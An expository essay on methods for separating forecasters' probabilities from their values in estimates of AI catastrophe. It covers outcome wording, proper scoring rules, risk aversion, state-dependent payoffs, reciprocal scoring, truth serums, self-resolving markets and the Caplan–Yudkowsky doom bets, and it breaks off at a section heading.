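# Methods for separating probabilities from values in forecasts about AI

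## How values can enter a probability

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often come as a single percentage called "p(doom)", the speaker's estimate of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% from Yann LeCun and about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, and almost 100% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who holds that nobody can control a superintelligent machine forever. Some of this spread reflects different expectations about what will happen, but some may reflect how bad the speakers think the outcomes would be, or what they want their listeners to do.

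Researchers have several methods for separating what forecasters expect from what they value. They define outcomes by observable facts, ask conditional questions, score and pay forecasters, hide names and other people's answers, have opponents work together, and build risk models with separate entries for probability and value.

Most of the evidence on how these methods perform on AI comes from a few exercises. The Forecasting Research Institute runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, which usually include superforecasters, the generalists with the best records in earlier tournaments. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) credits some of those earlier tournaments to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated threats to humanity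 and tried to persuade one another. In 2025 it began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The research group AI Impacts runs a separate survey, and its 2023 round collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

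### Credence, valuation and expected loss

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, stated as a probability. A valuation is a judgment of how good or bad an outcome would be, apart from how likely it is. The two meet when somebody has to decide what to do, and the usual formula multiplies them:

expected loss = probability × loss

Suppose one person gives an outcome a 1% chance and rates its badness at 1,000 on some scale, while another gives it a 10% chance and rates its badness at 100. Both calculate an expected loss of 10 and would pay the same amount to prevent the outcome. A listener who learns only how worried they are cannot infer the probability either person assigned.

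Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse probabilities with values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk notes that "risk" can mean the probability of an unwanted event or that probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity. "The risk from AI is high" could therefore express either a high credence that an unwanted event will happen or a high expected loss.

An expected loss can be large even when its probability is small, if the harm is great enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the bigger the possible harm, the lower the probability that justifies taking it seriously. The paper also addresses the standard objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", that a sufficiently enormous harm would then forbid almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. Someone who accepts the principle has no need to inflate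 a probability, since 1% is already alarming. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that one skeptic in a 2023 debate between AI skeptics and concerned experts reasoned this way. This participant thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance called for the same policy response, because both were "too damn high". People can therefore agree on policy even when their probabilities differ by a factor of 25.

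### The same facts at 35% and at 5%

Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, agree on every fact. Both give a 5% probability to human extinction and 30% to a separate outcome in which humans survive but AI displaces them as the main force in the world. A pollster asks each of them for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

| Outcome | Credence of both | Ruth's view | Omar's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | catastrophe | catastrophe |
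| Displacement, humans survive | 30% | catastrophe | not a catastrophe |
| Neither | 65% | not a catastrophe | not a catastrophe |
| Stated chance of catastrophe | | 35% | 5% |

Ruth adds the first two rows and answers 35%, while Omar counts only the first and answers 5%. They expect the same things to happen, so no experiment could bring their answers together, and a newspaper that reported a sevenfold disagreement about the future of AI would be wrong. The average of their answers, 20%, isn't a probability that either of them assigns to any outcome.

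Suppose Ruth and Omar both put the loss from extinction at 100, but Ruth puts the loss from displacement at 50 and Omar puts it at 0. Ruth's expected loss is 5% × 100 + 30% × 50 = 20, and Omar's is 5% × 100 + 30% × 0 = 5. They use the same probabilities, so the difference comes entirely from the loss they assign to displacement.

Matching headline numbers can be just as misleading. A third person, Ines, gives 35% to extinction and 0% to displacement. Her headline number is 35%, the same as Ruth's, but her probability of extinction is seven times Ruth's.

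The displacement outcome comes from a questionnaire in which Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. They add that some participants did not necessarily see this as a bad outcome. A question about "catastrophe" would have forced those participants to decide, without saying so, whether displacement was bad before they gave a number.

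### Wording, report and belief

Ruth and Omar differ because of how the outcome is worded. Values can also affect a stated probability by changing what a person reports or what they believe.

Loose wording is common in this field. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people use "doom" for varying scenarios, generally including extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). More careful wording doesn't always help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk partly by the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) found this definition unclear when applied to a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe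 as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about. By that definition, the regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes.

Defining existential catastrophe as a large drop in expected value may well be a philosophical improvement, but it would work badly in a survey question. Expected value is itself a sum of probabilities multiplied by values, so respondents would have to decide what is worth wanting and estimate how much of it the future holds before giving the chance of a large drop. Replacing "value" with "potential" would probably not remove the difficulty. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves suggests, without claiming a conclusive argument, that the two definitions are equivalent under the best interpretation of "potential".

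Rosenberg and colleagues instead defined existential catastrophe in mostly countable terms, as either extinction or at least a million years with a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's regime, with billions of subjects and a working economy, would not qualify, which some people would consider a serious omission. Whoever picks the thresholds still makes a judgment about what matters, but every respondent then answers the same question, so that judgment no longer varies between them.

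Values can also affect the probability a person states, even when they don't affect the one the person holds. Someone may state a higher probability to win attention for a cause, a lower one to avoid looking foolish, or whichever one their friends and colleagues expect. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained of excessive caution. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had published a risk estimate of 1% to 10% in 2017, but the commenter, drawing on private correspondence, believed that most specialists put the figure above 10%. This is one person's account of private opinions, so it is weak evidence that the gap existed, but it illustrates the mechanism well.

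People can distort a probability without meaning to mislead. An adviser who believes a disaster has a 2% chance of happening may say 10% because missing it would be so much worse than raising a false alarm. The number then works as a recommendation. Philosophers of science debated a similar problem in the 1950s. Richard Rudner and others claimed that scientists make ethical judgments whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should supply the probability and leave the decision to accept the hypothesis to whoever has to act on it. Most methods for separating probabilities from values in forecasts assume the same division of labour.

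Belief is the hardest of the three to inspect. Hope can lower a person's credence in disaster and dread can raise it, and the person then reports the result sincerely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* raises this as a possibility, without claiming to have found it. Its participants argued for weeks and barely converged, and the institute wonders how much of their belief came from explicit argument, how much from worldviews that are hard to articulate, and how much from motivated cognition, in which people reason toward a conclusion that suits them.

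Readers of that summary were quicker to assign motives. One commenter argued that people in AI safety have a large personal stake, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters could raise their estimates with little to lose. The commenter granted that superforecasters might have biases too. For example, a forecaster known for deflating dramatic predictions has that reputation to protect. People can suggest motives like these for every camp, but without measurement they can't tell whose estimates are biased.

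These distortions can also add up in a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 5% chance of extinction, but dread raises her belief to 8%, and she would say 15% in public to make people listen. The question asks about "catastrophe", which she takes to include displacement, so she adds 30 points and publishes 45%. A neutral definition would remove those 30 points, and a reward for honesty would remove another 7. The 3 points added by dread would remain, because she believes the 8%.

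### What each method works on

- A neutral outcome definition works on the wording, by letting people forecast deaths or economic output without first deciding what counts as bad.
- A conditional forecast works on the wording and the report, because it fixes in advance what a government or company does, so that the number can't double as a plea for them to do it.
- A proper scoring rule works on the report: a forecaster who receives such a score as payment maximises the expected payment by stating a true belief, as Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explain.
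- Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group, works on the report when the event itself lies too far off to score.
- Intersubjective resolution, which settles a question by what a panel later says, also works on the report, by giving a basis for payment where no direct observation will do.
- Blinding works mainly on the report, since a forecaster with no audience has nobody to signal to, and partly on belief, since people cannot drift toward answers they haven't seen.
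- Adversarial collaboration works on belief, by giving each side opponents who will look for its weak steps and an advance agreement on what evidence would change its mind.
- A risk decomposition works on wording and belief, by splitting the risk into steps and giving the badness of the outcome an entry of its own.

A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* mentions a simpler method related to reciprocal scoring, in which researchers ask respondents what other people will say. Researchers often do this because it eases the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer. The drawback is that respondents are then forecasting opinions instead of the event itself.

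### Tests of success

Researchers can judge whether a method has worked by checking whether answers stay stable when value-laden words are removed, whether forecasters are rewarded for reporting truthfully, whether the forecasts prove accurate, and whether gaps between camps shrink when people answer only about facts.

The best way to check whether a probability is stable across wordings is to give different wordings to randomly chosen groups, as Grace and colleagues did to measure framing effects. In one of their comparisons, half the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a certain year, and the other half gave the year by which the milestone would reach a certain probability. Neither version contains a moral word, so value-laden language could not explain a difference between the halves. A fair test of such language has to change the loaded word and keep everything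 else, including the event, the same.

Whether forecasters can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe is partly a matter of mathematics, and a designer can check the payment rule before anyone makes a forecast. A good rule ensures only that the report is honest. The forecaster in the example above would report 8% honestly and be paid for it.

A forecaster's accuracy can be evidence of whether hope or fear influenced their probabilities, but only where events settle the question. Nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction by 2100 for a long time, so researchers use nearer questions instead. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much success on questions about 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100. A forecaster may also be inaccurate because of poor information or bad luck rather than hope or fear.

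Ruth and Omar pass the last test perfectly. Ask them separately about extinction and displacement, and the 30-point gap between them falls to zero.

### Why a gap can persist without any help from values

A gap that survives neutral questions doesn't prove that values have influenced anyone's beliefs. Suppose two people start with credences of 0.1% and 20% in some disaster. They see the same evidence and agree that it is twice as likely to appear if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, both should double their odds. The first goes from 1:999 to 2:999, or about 0.2%. The second goes from 1:4 to 2:4, or about 33%. Neither has made a mistake, yet the gap has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 33.

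Skeptics and people concerned about AI risk seem to start from different assumptions. Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Concerned participants also put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. Differences in information matter too. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a 2025 study by Field in which disagreement among experts came partly from how much they had encountered the main ideas of AI safety.

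In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) make the most direct attempt to sort such disagreements by type. They used several language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair differed. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements (those that did not depend on another disagreement) concerned causes and effects, 25.7% concerned forecasts, and only 11.1% concerned what is desirable. For instance, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how gradually AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

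The method can detect conflicts of value. In the debate over AI companionship, about a third of the disagreements were evaluative. Because speakers often leave their values unstated, Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in missing premises. Still, they analysed what people said, which need not match their private reasoning. If dread had raised a guest's forecast, the guest would still have stated a forecast, and it would have been counted as one. The 11.1% is therefore good evidence that the speakers rarely argued about values, but much weaker evidence about whether values had shaped their beliefs.

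Two camps' forecasts can converge and still be distorted by values. If both camps have the same hope or fear, it would shift their probabilities in the same direction, and comparing their forecasts would not reveal the distortion.

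## What the theory of scoring rules allows

A forecaster who earns nothing for accuracy can believe 8% and report 15% at no loss. Under a proper scoring rule, that forecaster would expect a lower score for reporting 15% than for reporting 8%. Statisticians introduced these rules in the 1950s (Armantier and Treich, *Eliciting Beliefs*, 2010). They guarantee an honest report only under certain conditions, one of which fails when the question is whether AI will kill everyone.

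### Why the quadratic rule rewards honesty

The best-known rule is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score after Glenn Brier, who published it in a weather journal in 1950. Write p for what the forecaster believes and r for what the forecaster reports. In the version that Armantier and Treich use, the reward is

- 1 − (1 − r)² if the event occurs
- 1 − r² if it does not

Someone who reports 10% therefore gets 0.19 if the event occurs and 0.99 if it doesn't. Someone who reports 50% gets 0.75 either way. To find the best report, weight the two rewards by the forecaster's own credence:

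expected reward = p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The report r appears only in the last term. That term is a square with a minus sign in front, so the expected reward is highest when the square is zero, which happens when r = p.

Without the squaring, the reward would be 1 minus the distance between the report and the outcome. A forecaster with a credence of 10% who reports r would then expect a reward of 0.9 − 0.8r, and would do best by reporting 0%. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, note that under this linear rule a forecaster who cares only about expected money reports 0% if their credence is below one half and 100% if it is above.

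The quadratic rule is one of a large family. Armantier and Treich show that all the proper rules for yes-or-no events can be built from curves that bend upward. Any such curve g gives a rule that pays g(r) + (1 − r)g′(r) if the event occurs and g(r) − rg′(r) if it doesn't, where g′ is the slope of the curve. The expected reward is then g(r) + (p − r)g′(r), which is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at r. Each tangent lies below the curve except where it touches it, so the highest tangent at p is the one that touches the curve there, and the forecaster maximizes the expected reward by reporting r = p. The logarithmic rule, which pays log r if the event occurs and log(1 − r) if it doesn't, also belongs to the family.

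The formula for the quadratic rule also shows how much a forecaster loses by reporting dishonestly. A forecaster who believes 8% and says 15% loses, on average, 0.07², or 0.0049, of the maximum reward. If the maximum is $100, the loss is 49 cents. As under any proper rule, an honest report earns the most on average. But a forecaster who thinks a higher number would win attention for a cause, and values that attention at more than 49 cents, still has a reason to say 15%.

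### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

The derivation assumes that a forecaster cares only about the expected amount of money. Most people are risk-averse, which economists describe by saying that an extra dollar is worth less to them the more they already have. If the forecaster maximises expected utility instead of expected money, the best report under the quadratic rule satisfies

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (value of an extra dollar if the event occurs ÷ value of an extra dollar if it does not)

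The reported odds are the believed odds multiplied by a ratio of values. When the ratio is 1, the report is honest.

A forecaster with a credence of 10% who reports it honestly ends up with 0.19 if the event occurs and 0.99 if it doesn't. An extra dollar is worth more to her in the first case, where she is poorer, so her best report is above 10%. By the same reasoning, if her credence were 90%, her best report would be below 90%. Risk aversion always moves the report towards 50%, which pays the same whatever happens. Harrison and colleagues calculate that a moderately risk-averse person would report 34% with a credence of 30%, and 66% with a credence of 70%. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (2012) that risk aversion also compresses the reported probabilities when a question has more than two possible outcomes.

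Risk aversion could make two camps that are paid for their forecasts appear to disagree less than they do. If one camp believes 2% and the other 80%, risk aversion raises the first camp's reported number and lowers the second's, so the gap narrows even though neither camp's beliefs have changed.

As payments shrink to nothing, the distortion disappears for a forecaster with no other stake in the event, because people are nearly indifferent to risk over pennies. Reducing payments by less than that may not help. Armantier and Treich prove that smaller payments can make the distortion worse if a person's relative risk aversion, roughly their caution about losing a given fraction of their money, falls as the sums grow. Tiny payments also give people little reason to think hard.

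A better solution is to pay in lottery tickets. Harrison and colleagues illustrate this by drawing a ball that may be red or white from a cage. Each point of the score is a 1% chance of winning $50. Somebody who reports a 30% chance of red earns 51 points if the ball is red and 91 if it is white. A second draw then pays $50 with a probability of 51% or 91%, and nothing otherwise. Since the person ends up with either $50 or nothing, how they value sums in between doesn't matter. They do best by maximizing their overall chance of winning. That chance is the expected quadratic score, so the best report is their true credence, however risk-averse they are.

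The repair assumes that people treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chance of winning. Harrison and colleagues show that it can also work for some people who misweigh probabilities, so long as they always prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. Experiments can test whether real people respond to lottery tickets as the theory predicts. The theory also requires that the $50 be worth the same to the winner whether the ball is red or white, and no experiment can relax that requirement.

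### Forecasters with a stake in the event

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, argued that bets and scores reveal credences well enough if the sums are small, an assumption he called the hypothesis of rigidity. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the expert's fortune, apart from the payment for the forecast, must also be independent of the event. That requirement is easy to meet when the event is a draw of coloured balls, but hard to meet in forecasts about AI.

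*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; included in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) gives a fuller analysis, comparing three ways of eliciting a probability. In the first, the questioner offers the expert a choice between a prize if the event occurs and the same prize with a known chance, and adjusts that chance until the expert has no preference. The second is a scoring rule. In the third, the expert names a price for a promissory note that pays a fixed sum if the event occurs. If the expert values money in strict proportion to its amount, all three give the true credence. Otherwise, only the first reliably does, and only if the expert has no other stake in the event.

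Armantier and Treich derive how a scoring-rule forecast is biased when the forecaster also stands to gain a separate sum of money. A risk-averse forecaster who will receive a bonus if the event occurs should report a lower probability than she would without the bonus. The bonus makes an extra dollar worth less to her if the event occurs, so she lowers her report to earn more from the scoring rule if it doesn't. An engineer whose company shares will rise sharply if AI reaches some milestone would thus have a reason to understate the chance of the milestone in a paid tournament, even if the same shares gave him a reason to overstate it in public.

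A chance to bet on the event can distort a forecast more than a fixed stake does. Armantier and Treich consider a forecaster who may also place a bet at even money. Over a range of credences, her best plan is to report exactly 50% and adjust the size of her bet, so no one can tell from the report which credence in that range she holds. They add that outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't observe such stakes, which are often far larger than any reward for a forecast. Paying for forecasts in lottery tickets would help only if the forecaster's salary, shares and bets also paid out in lottery tickets.

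### Rewards whose value depends on the event

A stake changes how much money the forecaster has. An event can also change what money is worth to her, and economists call this state-dependent utility: a reward is worth more or less to a person depending on which event occurs. Let k be the value of the reward if the event occurs divided by its value if it doesn't. For simplicity, suppose that within each case the forecaster values money in proportion to its amount. The ratio in the earlier formula is then k, and solving for r gives

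r = pk/(pk + 1 − p)

The table shows the best report under the quadratic rule for three credences.

| Value of k | True credence 1% | True credence 10% | True credence 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 66.7% |

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI may make everyone ten times richer. A $100 prize would mean less to her in that world, so k is below 1 and her best report understates her credence in the boom. If she is asked about an economic collapse that would leave her poor, k is above 1 and her best report overstates her credence in the collapse. Shrinking the prize doesn't help, because k is a ratio and is the same for $1 as for $100. A tournament that paid everyone by a proper rule could therefore produce forecasts that overstate the chance of a collapse and understate the chance of a boom, even if no participant's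 hopes or fears had affected their beliefs.

A researcher who knew k could undo the distortion with simple algebra, but bets and scores don't reveal k. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example about currencies, simplified here. A bettor will pay the same price for a ticket worth $1 if the first of two candidates wins an election as for a ticket worth $1 if the second wins. An observer who counts in dollars concludes that the bettor gives each candidate a 50% chance. But suppose a dollar will be worth 100 yen if the first candidate wins and 150 yen if the second does. The bettor is then indifferent between a ticket worth 100 yen if the first candidate wins and one worth 150 yen if the second wins, so an observer who counts in yen concludes that the bettor gives the first candidate a 60% chance.

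Both observers have recorded the same preferences. The bettor is consistent, so no opponent could construct a set of bets on which she is sure to lose. Choosing between 50% and 60% requires knowing which currency, if either, is worth the same to her whoever wins. Fair betting odds are thus a product of belief and value, and they equal a degree of belief only if the value of the stakes is the same whatever the outcome.

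Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved a theorem about this difficulty in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996). As Armantier and Treich summarise it, no method that relies on the rates at which a person trades money paid in one event for money paid in another can give unbiased estimates of the person's beliefs if the experimenter can't observe the person's stakes. Neither knowing the person's utility function nor running several experiments would be enough. The formula for r makes this plausible. A report of 5.3% could come from a credence of 10% with k = 0.5, 5.3% with k = 1, or 2.7% with k = 2.

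Economists have looked for designs that avoid the theorem by using something other than small trades. Jaffray and Karni (1999) offer two in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*. One assumes that utility has an upper limit, so a large enough prize brings a person close to it whatever they already own. The other infers what the person owns from their choices before eliciting any probability. Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) gives an experimental design for people whose utility depends on the event. All such designs still need a prize that the person can value in every event.

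The economist Robin Hanson proposed a partial solution. Before the participants learn anything relevant, they play an insurance game that lets them move lottery tickets from one event to another. People who value tickets more if a certain event occurs buy more of them for that event. If everyone plays the game's equilibrium, they will afterwards act as if the value of a ticket didn't depend on the event and as if everyone had started from the same known probabilities. A proper scoring rule paid in tickets then elicits only what each participant has learned since the game.

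The result is the agreed starting probability updated by the participant's information, which isn't necessarily what the participant believes. That may be enough for somebody who wants to pool information. It is less useful for AI risk, because skeptics and concerned experts seem to differ in their starting assumptions, and the insurance game removes that difference. The game would also have to take place before the participants had any relevant information, so it is too late to use it with anyone already known for an opinion about AI.

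### A credence in one's own extinction

If the event is human extinction, k is 0, because a prize is worth nothing to a forecaster who is dead and has no surviving heirs. The formula then gives a best report of 0% for every credence below 100%. The forecaster can collect only if extinction does not happen, and in that case the rule pays most to whoever said 0%. If they care only about the payment, someone who thinks extinction has a 90% chance and someone who thinks it has a 0.1% chance should both say 0%, so readers could not infer what either believes from their reports.

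A payment cannot by itself reveal a forecaster's credence in human extinction, because the payment would be worth nothing to them if extinction happened. A larger prize would be worth nothing too. Lottery tickets don't solve the problem, because nobody would be left to hold the draw, and a donation to the forecaster's favourite charity would arrive when there was nobody left to help. A forecaster may still answer truthfully out of honesty or professional pride, but not because of the payment.

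Rewards due far in the future create a separate problem. A forecaster who is 60 today expects to be dead in 2100 whatever AI does. A reward due that year is worth almost nothing to her whether or not humanity survives, so it gives her little reason to prefer one report over another.

For lesser disasters, the distortion can lead forecasters to overstate the probability instead. A catastrophe might kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors so poor that they would value money twice as much as they do now. For a forecaster with a 90% chance of surviving it, k is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a credence of 10% becomes a best report of about 17%. A single tournament that asked about both extinction and this catastrophe would therefore reward forecasters for understating the probability of the first and overstating that of the second.

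### Reciprocal scoring

One response is to stop basing forecasters' rewards on whether the event happens. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. It recommends also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments.

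*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the main method of this kind, which the XPT later used. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. The larger the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the smaller the prize. The organiser can pay as soon as both groups have finished, while the forecasters are alive to spend the money. The payment doesn't depend on the event, so the problem of k disappears.

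Another problem takes its place, because people paid to match one another can match on any answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three say the same number. Whichever number they all say, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone.

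Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers with three assumptions. At least one forecaster, say Anna, always does the serious work. Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the tournament does. And everyone expects that people who do the work will arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too, so 500 million is the only equilibrium left. The third assumption is strong for AI risk, where people who have studied the question for years disagree by large factors.

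Private information is also a problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article has no reason to use it if nobody in the other group will have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Values can still bias the answers through what forecasters expect of each other. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a 2% chance but expects the other group's median to be 6%, because she thinks dread raises its members' estimates. Her best answer is 6%. If everyone in both groups reasons this way, they will all answer 6% and get the best possible score, even though none of them believes that number. The answers could also be too low, if everyone expected the others to avoid sounding alarmist.

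Karger and colleagues acknowledge the danger and rely on track records to reduce it. Forecasters who know that the other group has been well calibrated have little reason to expect it to be biased. This is a reasonable answer for questions like those on which the group has a record, such as elections and economic output. It is weaker for extinction, because nobody has a record on that question, and a forecaster may well think that a group with excellent judgment about elections is still biased about AI.

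### The Bayesian truth serum

In reciprocal scoring, respondents only predict other people's answers. In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each respondent gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined by a number of deaths, is above or below 5%. Everyone predicts that 20% of the group will say "above", but 30% do. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. People who said "above" get log(30/20), or about 0.41, and people who said "below" get log(70/80), or about −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than predicted. Respondents also earn points for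 accurate predictions of the shares.

Under this scheme, respondents should expect an honest answer to score best, because their own opinion is evidence of what others think. Someone who thinks the chance is above 5% should expect that view to be somewhat more common than people without it predict, which makes it the answer most likely to be more common than the group predicts. The argument requires a large group whose members started from the same assumptions, update by Bayes' rule and differ only in the evidence they have seen. A related method called choice-matching, by Cvitanić and others, also starts from shared assumptions. As Karger and colleagues describe it, a respondent's score depends partly on how well the people who chose the same answer predicted everyone's answers, so respondents benefit from choosing the same answer as people who share their view.

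Neither method checks answers against what actually happens. If a shared fear has led 300 people to believe sincerely that the chance is above 5%, the truth serum gives their answer the same score as if they had reached it by reading good papers. A camp could also cheat by secretly agreeing to say "above". If the rest of the group expects few people to give that answer, it becomes surprisingly common and earns the camp a bonus for exaggerating.

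The assumption that experts share a starting point is the one most likely to fail for AI. A concerned expert who believes that skeptics started from different premises has no particular reason to treat her own opinion as evidence of theirs.

### Self-resolving markets

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade on a future event and collect when it occurs. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a version that doesn't require anyone to observe the event. Participants state their probabilities one after another. After each report the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows whose report will be the last. The final prediction then takes the place of the outcome, and almost everyone's payment depends on how close their own prediction was to it.

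A participant who reports r is paid q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r), where q is the final prediction. This is a logarithmic score with q in place of the event's outcome. Participants maximise their expected payment by reporting the value of q they expect on average. If the last participant will have more information and will use it well, that average equals the participant's own credence. Suppose someone believes 10% and thinks that further evidence is equally likely to move a reasonable person to 4% or to 16%. They expect a final prediction of 10% on average, so their best report is the 10% they believe. If they expected the final prediction to average 13%, they would already have a reason to believe 13%.

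This is a neater argument than the one for reciprocal scoring, because the person who makes the final prediction knows more than the people scored against it. It still depends on everyone trusting that person's judgment. Someone who believes 10%, but expects the last participant to add 5 points out of dread, has an incentive to report 15%. The few people whose pay doesn't depend on the final prediction also need some other reason to be honest, and everyone else's incentive depends on what those few are likely to report.

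*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on markets that settle themselves. It calls the name misleading for the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which people report to a market maker in turn instead of trading with each other. It argues that an ordinary market that paid out on its own final price would be a bubble, because an asset in it would be worth only what the next buyer would pay. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled on final prices because the replications took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had thought they were in an ordinary market, so its success is no evidence that people would behave the same way if they knew that no outcome would ever be observed.

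### Bets paid in advance

One way to bet on extinction is to pay the pessimist first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The terms in Caplan (2017) include some value-laden language, such as a clause about cosmic resources going to "events of little humane value", but this is overridden by a plain test, under which the world has not ended if biological humans are still walking the earth.

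Each side now gets its money when it can use it. The bet gives a threshold instead of a probability. Let G be what one dollar would grow to by 2030, after inflation. A person who cares only about money should accept $100 now against $200 later if their credence in doom is above 1 − G/2. This threshold is 50% with no real interest, about 35% with real interest of 2% a year for 13 years, and about 17% at 4%. At 5.5%, a dollar would double without any bet, so the threshold falls to zero. Caplan described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

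Inferring a person's credence from their acceptance of the bet also assumes that both sides expect repayment and value money similarly at the two dates. Commenters on Caplan's post doubted much of this. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. Another commenter thought the most likely problem was that somebody would forget to settle or not bother. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for a debt due afterwards, and a third commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on how seriously he took the danger.

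Yudkowsky's motives make the bet even harder to interpret. He had recently lost two large bets, while Caplan kept winning his. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky "strongly prefers that the world not be destroyed" and was trying to exploit Caplan's winning record. Yudkowsky explained in a comment that the idea began as a joke and didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability. The most famous bet on AI extinction is therefore poor evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought extinction was when he made it.

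Later bets have stiffer terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will return $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same deadline. This bet runs for less than four years, so interest rates matter much less than they did in 2017, and the threshold at 2% real interest is about 46%. Colbourn had already taken a larger bet, described in the forum post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Its author, who put the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million, paid him €10,000. Colbourn or his heirs will owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027.

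The €10,000 went to PauseAI, an organisation Colbourn supports. Someone who thinks a euro given to PauseAI today does as much good as two euros of their own in 2028 would break even on those terms with zero credence in extinction.

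## Controlled experiments on payment, blinding and question format

A payment rule that rewards honesty in theory can still fail with real people. Researchers test this by randomly choosing who gets paid for accuracy and comparing their answers with everyone else's. The most relevant experiments come from American politics. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, and each side tends to give the answer that favors its own party. Researchers can check these facts and pay for correct answers immediately.

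### Paying Democrats and Republicans to be right

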